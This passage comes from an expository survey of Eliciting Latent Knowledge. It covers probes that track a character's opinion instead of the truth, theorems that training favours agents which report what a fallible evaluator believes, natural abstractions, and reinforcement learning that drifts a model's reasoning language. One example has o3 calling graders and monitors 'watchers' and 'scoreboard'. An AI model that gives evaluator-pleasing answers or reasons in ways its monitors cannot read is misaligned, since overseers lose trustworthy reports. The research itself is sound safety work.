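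A further theorem applies to any probe. Replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ on any set of questions reverses the probe's answers to those questions, but does not change a version of the loss that treats "yes" and "no" symmetrically. The loss therefore permits any pattern of answers, so the ambiguity in CCS is much greater than not knowing which side of a direction is true.

These theorems don't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can express it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy at judging the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, for CCS and two other unsupervised methods. The other two methods sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes,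 some with 100% accuracy.

They then replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her opinion, chosen at random, that the review was positive or negative. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the tone of the review. With a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may have been detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's verdict matched the one in the answer, rather than tracking an opinion.

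Another experiment avoids this problem because Alice never classifies the text being tested. In the prompt's examples, she classifies texts by topic correctly, except for texts about companies, which she misclassifies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer that Alice would give. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. The other two methods mostly stayed accurate.

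Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments. A linear probe could still recover the tone of the review from the activations, but the unsupervised methods picked out something else. These methods failed even though the model's concepts were close to human ones.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer methods have similar trouble. The models had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

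A test with political statements is closer to real use, because the researchers didn't have to insert the distraction. Each statement had two unrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about factual correctness, nearly all the methods tracked political leaning more closely. One of these methods was a probe trained on correct labels for an easier task, comparing numbers. ELK researchers hope that roughly this strategy, training on easier tasks where correct labels are available, will generalise.

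### How many features look like truth?

Burns, who led the work on CCS, had expected a model to contain other features that behave like truth, but hoped there would be only a few. A model might regularly represent whether a statement is true and whether people would call it true, but it would be unlikely to represent what a particular celebrity thinks unless the prompt mentioned that person. If so, researchers could run a method like CCS repeatedly, each time looking for a feature unlike those already found, and end up with a short list that includes the model's own belief.

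Choosing a feature from a short list takes little information. Ten yes-or-no facts can identify one of 1,024 features, if each fact rules out half of those that remain. One of Burns's ideas for choosing without labels was to use questions too hard for any human. The feature for human opinion should stay around 50% on these questions, while the feature for the model's belief should be close to 0% or 100%.

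Critics objected that language models are good at role-play, so they could contain hundreds of truth-like features, one for each point of view they can adopt. Farquhar and colleagues also expect many such features, since a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. Adding more consistency checks may not help much, because a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

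The experiments with Anna's cup suggest that both sides could be partly right. If a model keeps one place for a value and selects whose view to read when someone asks, it doesn't need a permanent truth-like feature for every person. Only a few truth-like features may be active at any time, as Burns hoped, but which ones would depend on the prompt. A list of these features made from one set of prompts might then be wrong for another.

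Burns's test with hard questions also works poorly in the SmartVault. It separates the two features when people know they don't know the answer, but a person watching hacked footage would confidently say that the diamond is safe. Confidence is also an unreliable signal in current methods. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths problems with political value judgements that have no correct answer, and found the methods about equally confident on both. They also tried combining 128 or 256 probes, hoping that at least some would track the truth. This helped with some distractions but was not reliable.

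Labels that go beyond human knowledge would be more useful. Gao credits Burns with the argument that a list of correct answers to questions people can't answer, such as the post's example of whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, would identify the translator. The translator therefore can't take many more bits to describe than the list does. Computer-checked proofs of conjectures that people could not settle can supply some of these labels, but they cover only mathematics, and a reporter that predicts what the proof checker will accept fits them just as well. Gao adds that a short description can specify an enormous computation, so the translator could still be a very complicated neural network that training is unlikely to find.

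### An impossibility theorem with shared variables

Friedl and colleagues prove theorems that show how much of the difficulty remains when the model and the human share concepts. They use causal influence diagrams to describe training. These are Bayes nets with two extra kinds of node. Ordinary nodes stand for facts about the world, a decision node for the agent's answer, and a utility node for the reward. An arrow from a fact to the decision node means that the agent can see that fact when it answers.

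One of their examples is an agent that answers questions about the weather from measurements such as temperature and rainfall. Sunshine affects these measurements, so the diagram has an arrow from sunshine to each of them, and the agent can use the measurements to guess whether the sun was out. But nobody measured the sunshine, so the developers can't reward an answer for matching it, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

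A separate diagram represents what the agent believes about the world. An answer is truthful if it matches the real value of the variable, and honest if it is the value the agent considers most probable. A referee who trusts a mistaken linesman gives an honest answer that is not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the environment, the same answers are truthful and honest for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information. Developers could then reward honesty by rewarding true answers, if they could always recognise which answers are true.

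To represent developers who can't, they add an evaluator that sees some of the facts, forms its own best guess, and rewards answers that match that guess. Their first main theorem concerns mistakes the agent can learn to predict. Suppose the agent can tell from the vault's data that there is a 0.9 probability the diamond is gone and a 0.8 probability the evaluator will judge it safe. "Gone" is the honest answer, but "safe" earns the reward 80% of the time, so every agent that does as well as possible in training will say "safe".

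Random mistakes need not have this effect. If the evaluator is wrong at random one time in ten, it will say "gone" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the honest answer still gets the most reward. In the weak-to-strong experiments, students often outperformed supervisors that made systematic mistakes. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only agents that are optimal on the training data. The students were not optimal in this sense, because they had not learned to reproduce all of their supervisors' errors.

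The other main theorem covers an evaluator that makes mistakes only outside training. In training, rewarding the truth and rewarding agreement with this evaluator favour exactly the same behaviour. A strategy is *indifferent* between equally capable agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. Such a strategy may therefore produce an agent that simulates the evaluator.

The proof shows that the bad agent is a possible result, but not how probable it is. It rules out a guarantee based on behaviour alone. A strategy could still favour one agent over another on other grounds, such as by penalising complexity or inspecting the agent's internals. Experiments are needed to test whether any of these strategies reliably favours honesty.

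Because the theorems assume shared variables, none of the difficulty they prove can come from alien concepts.

### What language models can still test

ELK thus involves two difficulties: computing the human concept from the model's internal state, and getting training to select that computation over a prediction of what people would say. Learning from human text makes the computation easier, but it can make the selection harder because the text contains many opinions that could be selected by mistake. The disanalogy argument is strong when applied to experiments that test only the computation, but much weaker for those that test the selection.

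An experiment tests selection only if the model can predict the wrong answer as easily as the right one and the two differ on the test questions. Alice's opinions meet both conditions. The mistakes of a small language model supervising a large one probably don't, since the large model has had little training in predicting them. If a method recovers the truth when a simple and tempting opinion is also available, a short translation can't fully explain its success.

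A failure in such an experiment usually suggests failure in harder cases too, because a longer translation puts the translator at a further disadvantage. The exception is a predictor trained on footage with no people in it, which might have no ready model of human opinion. The simulator would then need 5,000 bits again while the translator might need only 40, so a complexity penalty that fails on a language model could succeed. But a system that predicts the world well enough to be dangerous will probably have to predict people as well, and its model of them would again make the simulator simple to specify.

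## Would models trained without human text form human-like concepts anyway?

The disanalogy argument depends on the claim that language models have human-like concepts because they learned from human text. But a predictor trained only on camera footage might also form a variable for "diamond", because that variable helps predict footage of a room with a diamond in it. Its concepts might then be about as close to ours as a language model's are, and results from language models would apply to it much better than the argument implies.

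### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has developed this reply as the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he divides into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that most details of a system do not affect things far away from it, so a short summary is enough to predict its distant effects. For example, a gear contains a vast number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that very different learners come to use roughly the same summaries.

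Chaos is one reason to expect short summaries. Suppose some balls bounce around a box without losing energy. A tiny uncertainty about one ball's direction grows with every collision, until the starting positions are useless for predicting where any ball is. The total energy, the number of balls and the size of the box stay the same, so a predictor of any design can then use only these.

The hypothesis could be true of some concepts and false of others. What counts as a tree depends mostly on trees, but what counts as justice probably also depends on human instincts and history, which a learner that never encounters people would have no basis for reproducing. The vault example involves both kinds of concept, since whether the diamond is inside is a matter of geometry but whether it was stolen depends on who owns it. The owner can still get most of what they need by asking where the diamond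 is.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly identified its possible meanings before they hear it. This suggests that people divide up the world in similar ways even before they share a language. But people also share a brain design, so this is weaker evidence about machines.

### When a translation must exist

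The main theorem in "Natural Latents" is about two agents who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. It gives the conditions, called mediation and redundancy, under which one agent can be sure that its own latent is a function of the other's.

A latent Λ satisfies mediation if, for someone who knows Λ, neither part of the world gives any further information about the other:

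P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ satisfies redundancy if either part alone is enough to determine it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Few interesting variables meet this condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also allow an approximate version, in which someone who sees only one part has at most ε bits of uncertainty left about Λ.

A latent that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*. One example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. It can be measured in any region of the gas, and once it is known, the exact motions of the molecules in one region give almost no information about those in a distant one.

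Suppose both agents agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, and each agent's latent satisfies mediation. Then the first agent can guarantee that its latent is a function of the other's, whichever latent the other uses, if and only if the first agent's latent is natural.

If Λ is redundant, X₁ and X₂ both contain it, so it is part of what they have in common. The other agent's latent satisfies mediation, so it must include everything they have in common, and it therefore determines Λ. Conversely, if every latent that satisfies mediation determines Λ, then X₁ and X₂ must each determine it, because the other agent could use either one as its latent and each trivially satisfies mediation. Λ is then a function of X₁ and also of X₂, which makes it redundant by definition.

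Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the two batches are independent given the bias. The majority side is approximately redundant, because the two batches nearly always have the same majority. On average, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first.

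A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03. The bias is that close to one half about 6% of the time, and in those cases the majority side is almost a toss-up, so the uncertainty about it is about 1 bit. The average is therefore about 0.06 bits.

The errors in the approximate theorem add up, with the redundancy error counted twice, so any latent that satisfies mediation determines the majority side to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. An agent might have no concept of "bias" and think only about how the coin's weight is distributed. If its concept explains everything the two batches have in common, one can still almost always work out from it which side comes up more often.

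### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem shows that a translation exists, but it doesn't limit how long that translation can be. In the toy vault with arbitrary codes, "in the vault" is a function of the predictor's variable, as the theorem requires, but writing out that function takes about 11,400 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect fewer such cases. Every latent that satisfies mediation contains at least as much information as the natural latent, so a system that must pass information through a narrow channel will tend to represent the natural latent itself. This seems plausible for networks whose capacity is small compared with the world they predict, but the argument weakens as capacity grows. A natural latent also needn't be a short summary. Wentworth used to assume it would be, partly from his intuitions about physics, but has since conceded that this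 is arguably false in general.

The condition that both agents make the same predictions is also a problem for ELK. This only has to be true for X₁ and X₂, so a person and an AI can disagree about everything else. But a predictor with information that the camera has been hacked makes different predictions from a person who lacks it, and that is when the owner needs a translation.

Even when the agents do agree, the approximate theorem limits only the average error. Suppose that in one scene out of 1,000, a thief takes the diamond and makes both cameras show it still in place. In the other 999, the diamond is safe and both cameras show it. Someone watching either camera has only 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there, so this fact counts as very nearly redundant. The theorem then guarantees that the predictor's latent determines the fact to within about 0.023 bits. But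 a latent that ignored every theft would leave just 0.011 bits of uncertainty, well within the guarantee, so the predictor's concept can match ours very closely on average and still miss every theft.

Some pairs of observations have no natural latent, even approximately. Wentworth and Lorell once thought they had proved that their simpler formulation lost no generality. According to an update in *Natural Latents*, their post about the paper, the proof had a fatal flaw and the problem is still open.

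### Wentworth and Yudkowsky

In his 2024 post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree mainly because Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thinks advanced AI will very probably kill everyone, had written earlier that an AI doesn't build its thoughts from human concepts and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

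Wentworth accepts that if this were true, the situation would be close to hopeless. A faithful translation of human concepts would be very long in the system's internal language and might not fit in the system. An AI could not reliably follow instructions, because it could not represent what the words mean, and interpretability would give only weak correlations that fail in new situations. He puts the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right at perhaps 10–20%.

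In reply, Yudkowsky expects an AI's concepts to match human ones most closely when they are purely predictive concepts about the natural world, and he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects a worse match for concepts about possible actions, and the worst for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. "Easy to understand" is reflective in this sense, and an AI might have no equivalent because it has nothing like human effort. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective too. Martin Randall, commenting on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, finds this starkly different from Yudkowsky's earlier statement, though he allows that both statements may express Yudkowsky's view imperfectly.

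The diamond's location seems to fall in the category where Yudkowsky expects AI and human concepts to match most closely. ELK avoids many of the concepts he worries about most, because narrow elicitation doesn't require the AI to have a concept of human values. Questions about the model's own computation, such as whether it carried a one when it added 36 and 59, are more at risk of a mismatch.

Another commenter objected that anything that predicts people well needs to represent their values, because these affect what people do. This is probably right, but it doesn't show that the AI uses human concepts to predict anything else. An extreme case is an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. Its model would contain people and all their concepts, but the AI would never use those concepts to predict anything.

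Yudkowsky also suspects that more of the disagreement is about whether machine learning can reliably point an AI in any direction its builders choose, even if a fairly short mapping to its concepts exists. In ELK, this is the problem of getting training to select the direct translator. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either. So although they disagree about how alien AI concepts will be, both think that the existence of a short translation is not enough.

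In *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, Gao expects an AI's ontology to diverge further from ours as it becomes more capable, especially beyond human level. This could happen with the coin, for example. People treat a toss as random because they can't calculate how the coin will land. A predictor with enough computing power could model the coin's spin and the air currents, and would gain little from the concept of bias. The theorem still holds, because such a predictor no longer makes the same predictions about the flips as Carol does. But this suggests that the guarantee covers less and less as an AI gets better at predicting than people are. It's unclear how soon this would matter, because any real system has limited computing power and has to summarise most of what it models.

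### Chess without human games

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. It plays far better than any person when its network is combined with a search through possible moves. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues searched the network for human chess concepts.

They took many of the concepts from the scoring function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. These included the safety of the king, the mobility of the pieces, and the total score for a position. They added 116 more specific ones, such as forks and pins. For each concept, they fitted linear probes to every layer at many stages of training and measured

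r² = 1 − (the probe's squared error) / (the squared error of always guessing the average)

so that a perfect probe scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. As controls, they also fitted probes to the raw board and to random numbers.

Early in training, probes of AlphaZero's activations were close to useless for predicting Stockfish's total score. From step 64,000 of a million-step run onwards, they had an r² above 0.75 after ten layers. Many of the probed concepts began to emerge at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run from scratch produced a very similar pattern. When the researchers predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the pieces on the board, the weights settled near the piece values given in chess books. Mini (2022), in *[ASoT] Natural abstractions and AlphaZero*, considers these findings relevant to the natural abstraction hypothesis because AlphaZero had no human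 data.

The probes didn't detect some concepts. A few had an r² near zero in every layer, and many of the weakest involved pawns. The method may be partly responsible, because it penalised probes for using many activations, which makes a concept spread across the board hard to detect.

Even with a high r², the translation could be longer than in the easiest toy vault. Each layer has 16,384 activations, so identifying one takes 14 bits. If a probe used a hundred activations, identifying them could take up to 1,400 bits, plus more for the weights.

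McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe's estimate differed most from Stockfish's actual score. In 12 of these, the estimate was more favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function can leave out such captures because the program searches further ahead during an exchange, whereas AlphaZero's network has to account for some of them itself. The two programs' concepts of a good position match well overall but differ systematically in one kind of situation. A reporter for a vault could likewise translate correctly in ordinary scenes and wrongly in one unusual type.

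AlphaZero trained without human data, but the probes tested only for concepts that people had already defined, using positions from games that people had played. The results therefore show that AlphaZero has many human concepts, but not what share of its concepts are human. People also invented the rules of chess, which made concepts such as "check" available to any player from the start.

### Concepts that fade and concepts people can learn

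Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from a different network, which has 270 million parameters and plays at grandmaster level. Probes for six human concepts, including control of the centre, were 70–85% accurate in the early layers but only 50–65% accurate by layer 15. The paper describes this as a drift from human-like to alien representations.

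McGrath and colleagues had seen a similar fall for some of AlphaZero's concepts, such as threats. They suggested that the network may use a concept in a calculation and then discard it, or may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. The last layers of a chess network only need to pick a move, so there is no obvious reason for them to keep information about who controls the centre. A person who has chosen a move might also have stopped thinking about the centre. The fall is therefore weak evidence of alien concepts, but it does mean that a reporter attached to the wrong layer would miss a lot.

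Finding out what AlphaZero knows that people don't requires starting from the network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted directions from its activations that might represent new chess concepts. They discarded the 97.6% of candidates that a second network couldn't learn to apply from example positions. They then discarded 27.1% of the remainder because they weren't novel enough compared with human play. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

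Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on some of these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles. All of them improved:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

So experts can learn from examples at least some of the concepts that AlphaZero has and people lacked. But the samples are small. One more correct answer on a 16-puzzle test would produce a gain as large as the fourth player's, and practice may explain some of the improvement.

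Many of the 97.6% of directions that the filter rejected were probably artefacts of the search rather than concepts. But the filter would also have removed any AlphaZero concepts that are very hard to convey through examples, so the experiment can't show how common such concepts are.

Go players know that a group of stones with two separate enclosed spaces, called eyes, is safe from capture. KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than people, seems to have learned an approximation to this rule that fails in unusual positions, and opponents can beat it by setting these positions up. This could count as a failure of convergence, since the program missed a concept that beginners learn. It could also be that the concept is natural and the program just hadn't played enough games in which its approximation failed. On either view, learners can converge in common situations without agreeing in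 rare ones.

### Mine and yours

Othello is a board game in which players take turns placing black and white discs and flipping each other's. In 2022, researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT, built like a small language model, to predict the next move from a list of the moves so far. Many of the games consisted of random legal moves, so they contained no human strategy. The researchers did not give the network the rules or a description of the board.

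The researchers wanted to know whether the network kept track of the board anyway. Linear probes for whether each square was black, white or empty did badly, reaching only about 75% accuracy in later tests. More complex probes did much better. The network seemed to represent the board, but in a complicated way.

In 2023, other researchers found a simpler description. The network recorded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were more than 99% accurate. Changing the activations along the probes' directions changed which moves the network predicted, so it was using this information.

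Simple algebra shows why the first probes failed. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m and t have the same sign. A linear probe for "black" would need a weighted sum am + bt + c that is positive when the signs match and negative when they differ. Adding the two cases where they match gives 2c > 0, and adding the two where they differ gives 2c < 0, so no choice of weights works.

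The translation is very short, because it only requires multiplying m by t. A failed probe therefore isn't good evidence that a concept is missing or that its translation is long. The network's concept was also familiar, though researchers didn't think to look for it at first. The two ontologies differed only in their reference point, so a reporter that could multiply two variables could have translated between them.

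### Orbits without forces

Good prediction doesn't always produce the concepts that scientists use. In 2025, researchers at Harvard and MIT trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, according to which the force between two bodies is

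F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

To do this, they fine-tuned the model to predict the force on a planet and used an algorithm to find a formula that fitted its predictions. If the model had been using something like Newton's law, its predictions after fine-tuning should have followed that law. Instead, the algorithm found formulas that made no physical sense and that differed between samples of solar systems. In a related test, models trained on Othello tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves, which is a reasonable shortcut if the only task is to predict the next move.

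This counts against the idea that good predictors converge on the concepts of physics, but perhaps less against the natural abstraction hypothesis. Kepler described planetary motion without knowing Newton's law, and one can predict an orbit from the size, shape and orientation of its ellipse and the planet's timing. If X₁ and X₂ are an early and a late stretch of one planet's path, one can work out the ellipse and timing from either stretch. The ellipse and timing also account for everything the two stretches have in common, so they satisfy both conditions for a natural latent. The force at a given moment is not a natural latent here, because it changes as the planet moves. On this reading, a model that learned ellipses and not forces would be doing what the hypothesis predicts.

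For ELK, the result is more worrying. People understand force well, and the concept applies unambiguously to every orbit the model saw, so "How strong is the pull on this planet?" is a fair question for narrow elicitation. But the model apparently didn't need to represent the answer to make its predictions. A reporter could compute the force from the masses and the distance with a short formula, but only if it already contained that formula or training found it.

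### Words and pictures

In 2024, a group at MIT also compared networks trained on text with networks trained on images. Wentworth and Lorell cite the comparison as evidence that modern networks largely converge on common representations. The group took about a thousand captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model placed closest to it, and did the same for its caption with a language model. They then measured how many of the ten captions belonged to the ten pictures. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models.

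The highest overlap was about 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01, so the two kinds of model have something in common, but most of the neighbours were different. It was unclear how much of that difference was noise.

Work in 2026 weakened the case further. One group found that larger networks score higher on common measures of similarity even if they have nothing relevant in common. After they corrected for this, the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of the representations largely disappeared, although items that were close neighbours in one model still tended to be close neighbours in another. Other researchers found that this overlap in neighbours fell substantially when they compared millions of items instead of about a thousand. With so many items, the nearest neighbours are very similar to each other, so the models' representations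 have to match on fine distinctions and not just on broad topics. A reporter would need that finer match to tell a diamond from a good fake, because a match on broad topics would only help it with differences as large as that between a vault and a beach.

The image version of OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment, in which AlexNet supervised a student pretrained with DINO, is a more direct test of whether a vision model has human categories. The researchers trained only a linear probe on the student's activations to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. With correct labels, the best probe was right 74.9% of the time. With labels from AlexNet, which was right only 56.6% of the time, it reached 64.2%. The performance gap recovered was therefore

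(64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3, or about 42%.

The 74.9% is arguably the more important number here. A network trained without any text learned features from which a weighted sum can mostly recover a thousand human categories, many as specific as a breed of dog.

DINO's training method may explain some of this. It cuts several pieces out of each picture and trains the network to produce similar outputs for all of them. The network therefore has to find properties that are recoverable from any single piece, which is very close to the redundancy condition. Wentworth and Lorell explain redundancy with almost the same example, in which one can tell a bike's colour from any small patch of it. The experiment is good evidence that a learner trained to find redundant variables finds human categories, but a network trained to predict the next frame of a video might be under less pressure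 to find them.

People also strongly influenced the pictures. They were collected by searching for the category names, and photographers tend to put what interests them near the middle of the frame. Footage from a vault camera that points at an empty floor for most of the night would help a network much less. A vision model can thus learn from human choices without reading any text, so a fair test of convergence would need data that nobody had selected or framed in this way.

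### Proteins and genomes

Biological sequences come closer to being data that human concepts didn't shape. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. Researchers train models to fill in missing letters, much as language models predict words. People decide which organisms to sequence, but the sequences evolved long before anyone had concepts for describing them.

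In 2024, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a protein model, and found up to 2,548 features per layer that corresponded closely to known biological concepts. The features covered up to 143 concepts, including the sites where proteins bind to other molecules. Individual neurons matched far fewer concepts. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life, has features that mark the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, although its training data did not label them.

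These are some of the best examples of convergence because biologists worked out binding sites and gene boundaries largely through experiments on molecules and cells, while the models learned the same concepts from letters alone. The likely explanation is that cells treat these parts of a sequence differently, which leaves statistical traces that any good predictor can use. Concepts of this kind seem to come from the world and not from human language.

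The counts still depend on human labels, because the researchers matched features to concepts using a database of what biologists knew about each protein. A feature with no match might be noise, undiscovered biology, or part of a way of describing proteins that has no simple human equivalent. The database can't distinguish between these, and the last kind would be the most informative about how alien a model's concepts can be.

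## Does extensive reinforcement learning move a model's concepts away from human ones?

The most capable AI systems learn from human text first and then go through reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct answer or a working program however the model arrives at it. The second reply to the disanalogy argument is that this later training may move their concepts away from human ones. If a model can get better results with concepts no person has, the reward does not favor keeping the human ones. Text-trained models would then gradually turn into the alien predictors that ELK researchers worry about. Experiments on them would become more representative of the ELK problem, but results from today's models might not hold for their successors.

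Reinforcement learning could change the words a model uses in its written reasoning, what its internal features represent, or which concepts it has at all. In the vault example, a model might start writing "the scoreboard" in place of "the cameras". A direction that tracked whether the diamond was in the vault might come to track whether the cameras would show it there. Or the model might stop using any concept like "diamond" and plan with variables that have no human counterpart. Any of these changes could happen without the others. A change in wording need not mean the model's concepts have changed, and a model could still write fluent English after its internal features had changed completely.

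### What the usual objective rewards

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. Training then maximises

E[r] − β · D(π‖π₀)

where E[r] is the average reward, π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the outputs y that the model in training produces. It is zero when the two models give every output the same probability.

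In this objective, the best possible model gives each output a probability proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β). Suppose the starting model has only two ways of writing out a solution, plain English 99% of the time and a private shorthand 1% of the time. The best share of shorthand depends on β and on whether shorthand earns more:

| β | Share of shorthand if both earn the same reward | Share of shorthand if it earns 0.1 more |
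|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 0.02 | 1% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 99.6% |
| 0 | Any share is equally good | 100% |

A complete switch to shorthand has a divergence of log(1/0.01), or about 4.6. This adds a penalty of 4.6β and a gain of 0.1, so switching beats keeping the old mix of English and shorthand once β is below about 0.022. With no penalty, any advantage is enough to favor the switch. If there is also no advantage, both styles score equally under the objective, and the result depends on how training proceeds.

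*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) describes the penalty as optional. But reinforcement learning can keep a model close to its start even without one, because it can only reward outputs that the model produces, and at first nearly all of these are in plain English. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that when there are many ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find one that diverges little from the original model. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, can end up arbitrarily far away. This is somewhat reassuring, but if a task requires something new, even the nearest solution might be far from the original model.

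The divergence is also a poor measure of what matters for ELK, because it compares only output probabilities. Two networks with identical output probabilities have a divergence of zero, even if one of them computes those probabilities from unrecognisable concepts. A large divergence can be just as uninformative. *exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* reports experiments that used a negative β, which rewarded small models for diverging. The models often solved the problems in legible English and then added long strings of meaningless characters, presumably because this was the easiest way to diverge.

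### Strange words in written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have looked there for signs that the models' concepts are drifting from human ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. The resulting model's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. Discouraging the switching made the reasoning more readable but lowered performance. The switching is weak evidence that the model's concepts became less human, since bilingual people also change languages mid-sentence.

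More worryingly, a 2025 paper by Jose reported that DeepSeek-R1, a related model, often wrote unreadable passages. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran the experiment with a different company hosting the model. The average illegibility score, assigned by another language model, fell from 4.31 to 2.28, and the share of scores of 7 or more fell from 20% to zero. The model also answered more questions correctly, so the original host had probably been running it badly. Jose largely accepted this but pointed out that illegible text might still help a model somewhat, even if legible text would help it more.

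The evidence from OpenAI's models is harder to attribute to a faulty set-up. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed the model o3 through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. As training went on, o3 reasoned more about how tasks might be graded or monitored, and used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was grading or monitoring them. These words were rare early in training, but became more common and more often referred to something outside the scenario in the prompt. The researchers noticed the new meanings only after extensive manual review.

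People already have the idea of someone checking their work, so o3 had attached new words to a familiar concept. In the terms of the toy vault, picking one word out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits, so this kind of drift hardly lengthens the translation once someone has found it. But a reader who took "scoreboard" literally would misunderstand o3's reasoning.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, explain why such changes are possible. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model's working can change in any way that still leads to that answer. They prove that this kind of training doesn't limit how far a model's language can depart from human language, whereas training it to imitate a fixed set of examples does limit it.

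They also prove that limiting the departure limits the reward a model can reach, and suggest that readable reasoning may have to be given up as models advance. I̶n̶ ̶f̶a̶c̶t̶ 

the proof shows less than that. Their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the working, and it is infinite for any model that never gives the wrong answers people sometimes give. A model that wrote impeccable English and was always right would count as having drifted infinitely far.

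In more informative experiments, Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school maths problems, once by reinforcement learning and once by imitation. Other models then read part of each solution, without the question, and guessed which answer it was leading to. For Llama and Gemma, solutions were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation, even between versions with similar accuracy. Copies of these models from separate training runs also had more trouble following one another's solutions, so they had not converged on a common shorthand. Qwen's solutions remained almost as easy to follow. Qwen could already solve most of the problems before training, and Sullivan and Koller suspect that drift mainly occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour. This is plausible but not established, since they tested only three models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

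Current models still produce odd language. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2026 study that found illegible text in the reasoning of frontier models, and they reproduce some from an evaluation of GPT-5. They also describe the peculiar style of Anthropic's Claude models, which users have built tools to translate. In their example, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" means that only owners can merge, so the odd wording again expresses an ordinary concept.

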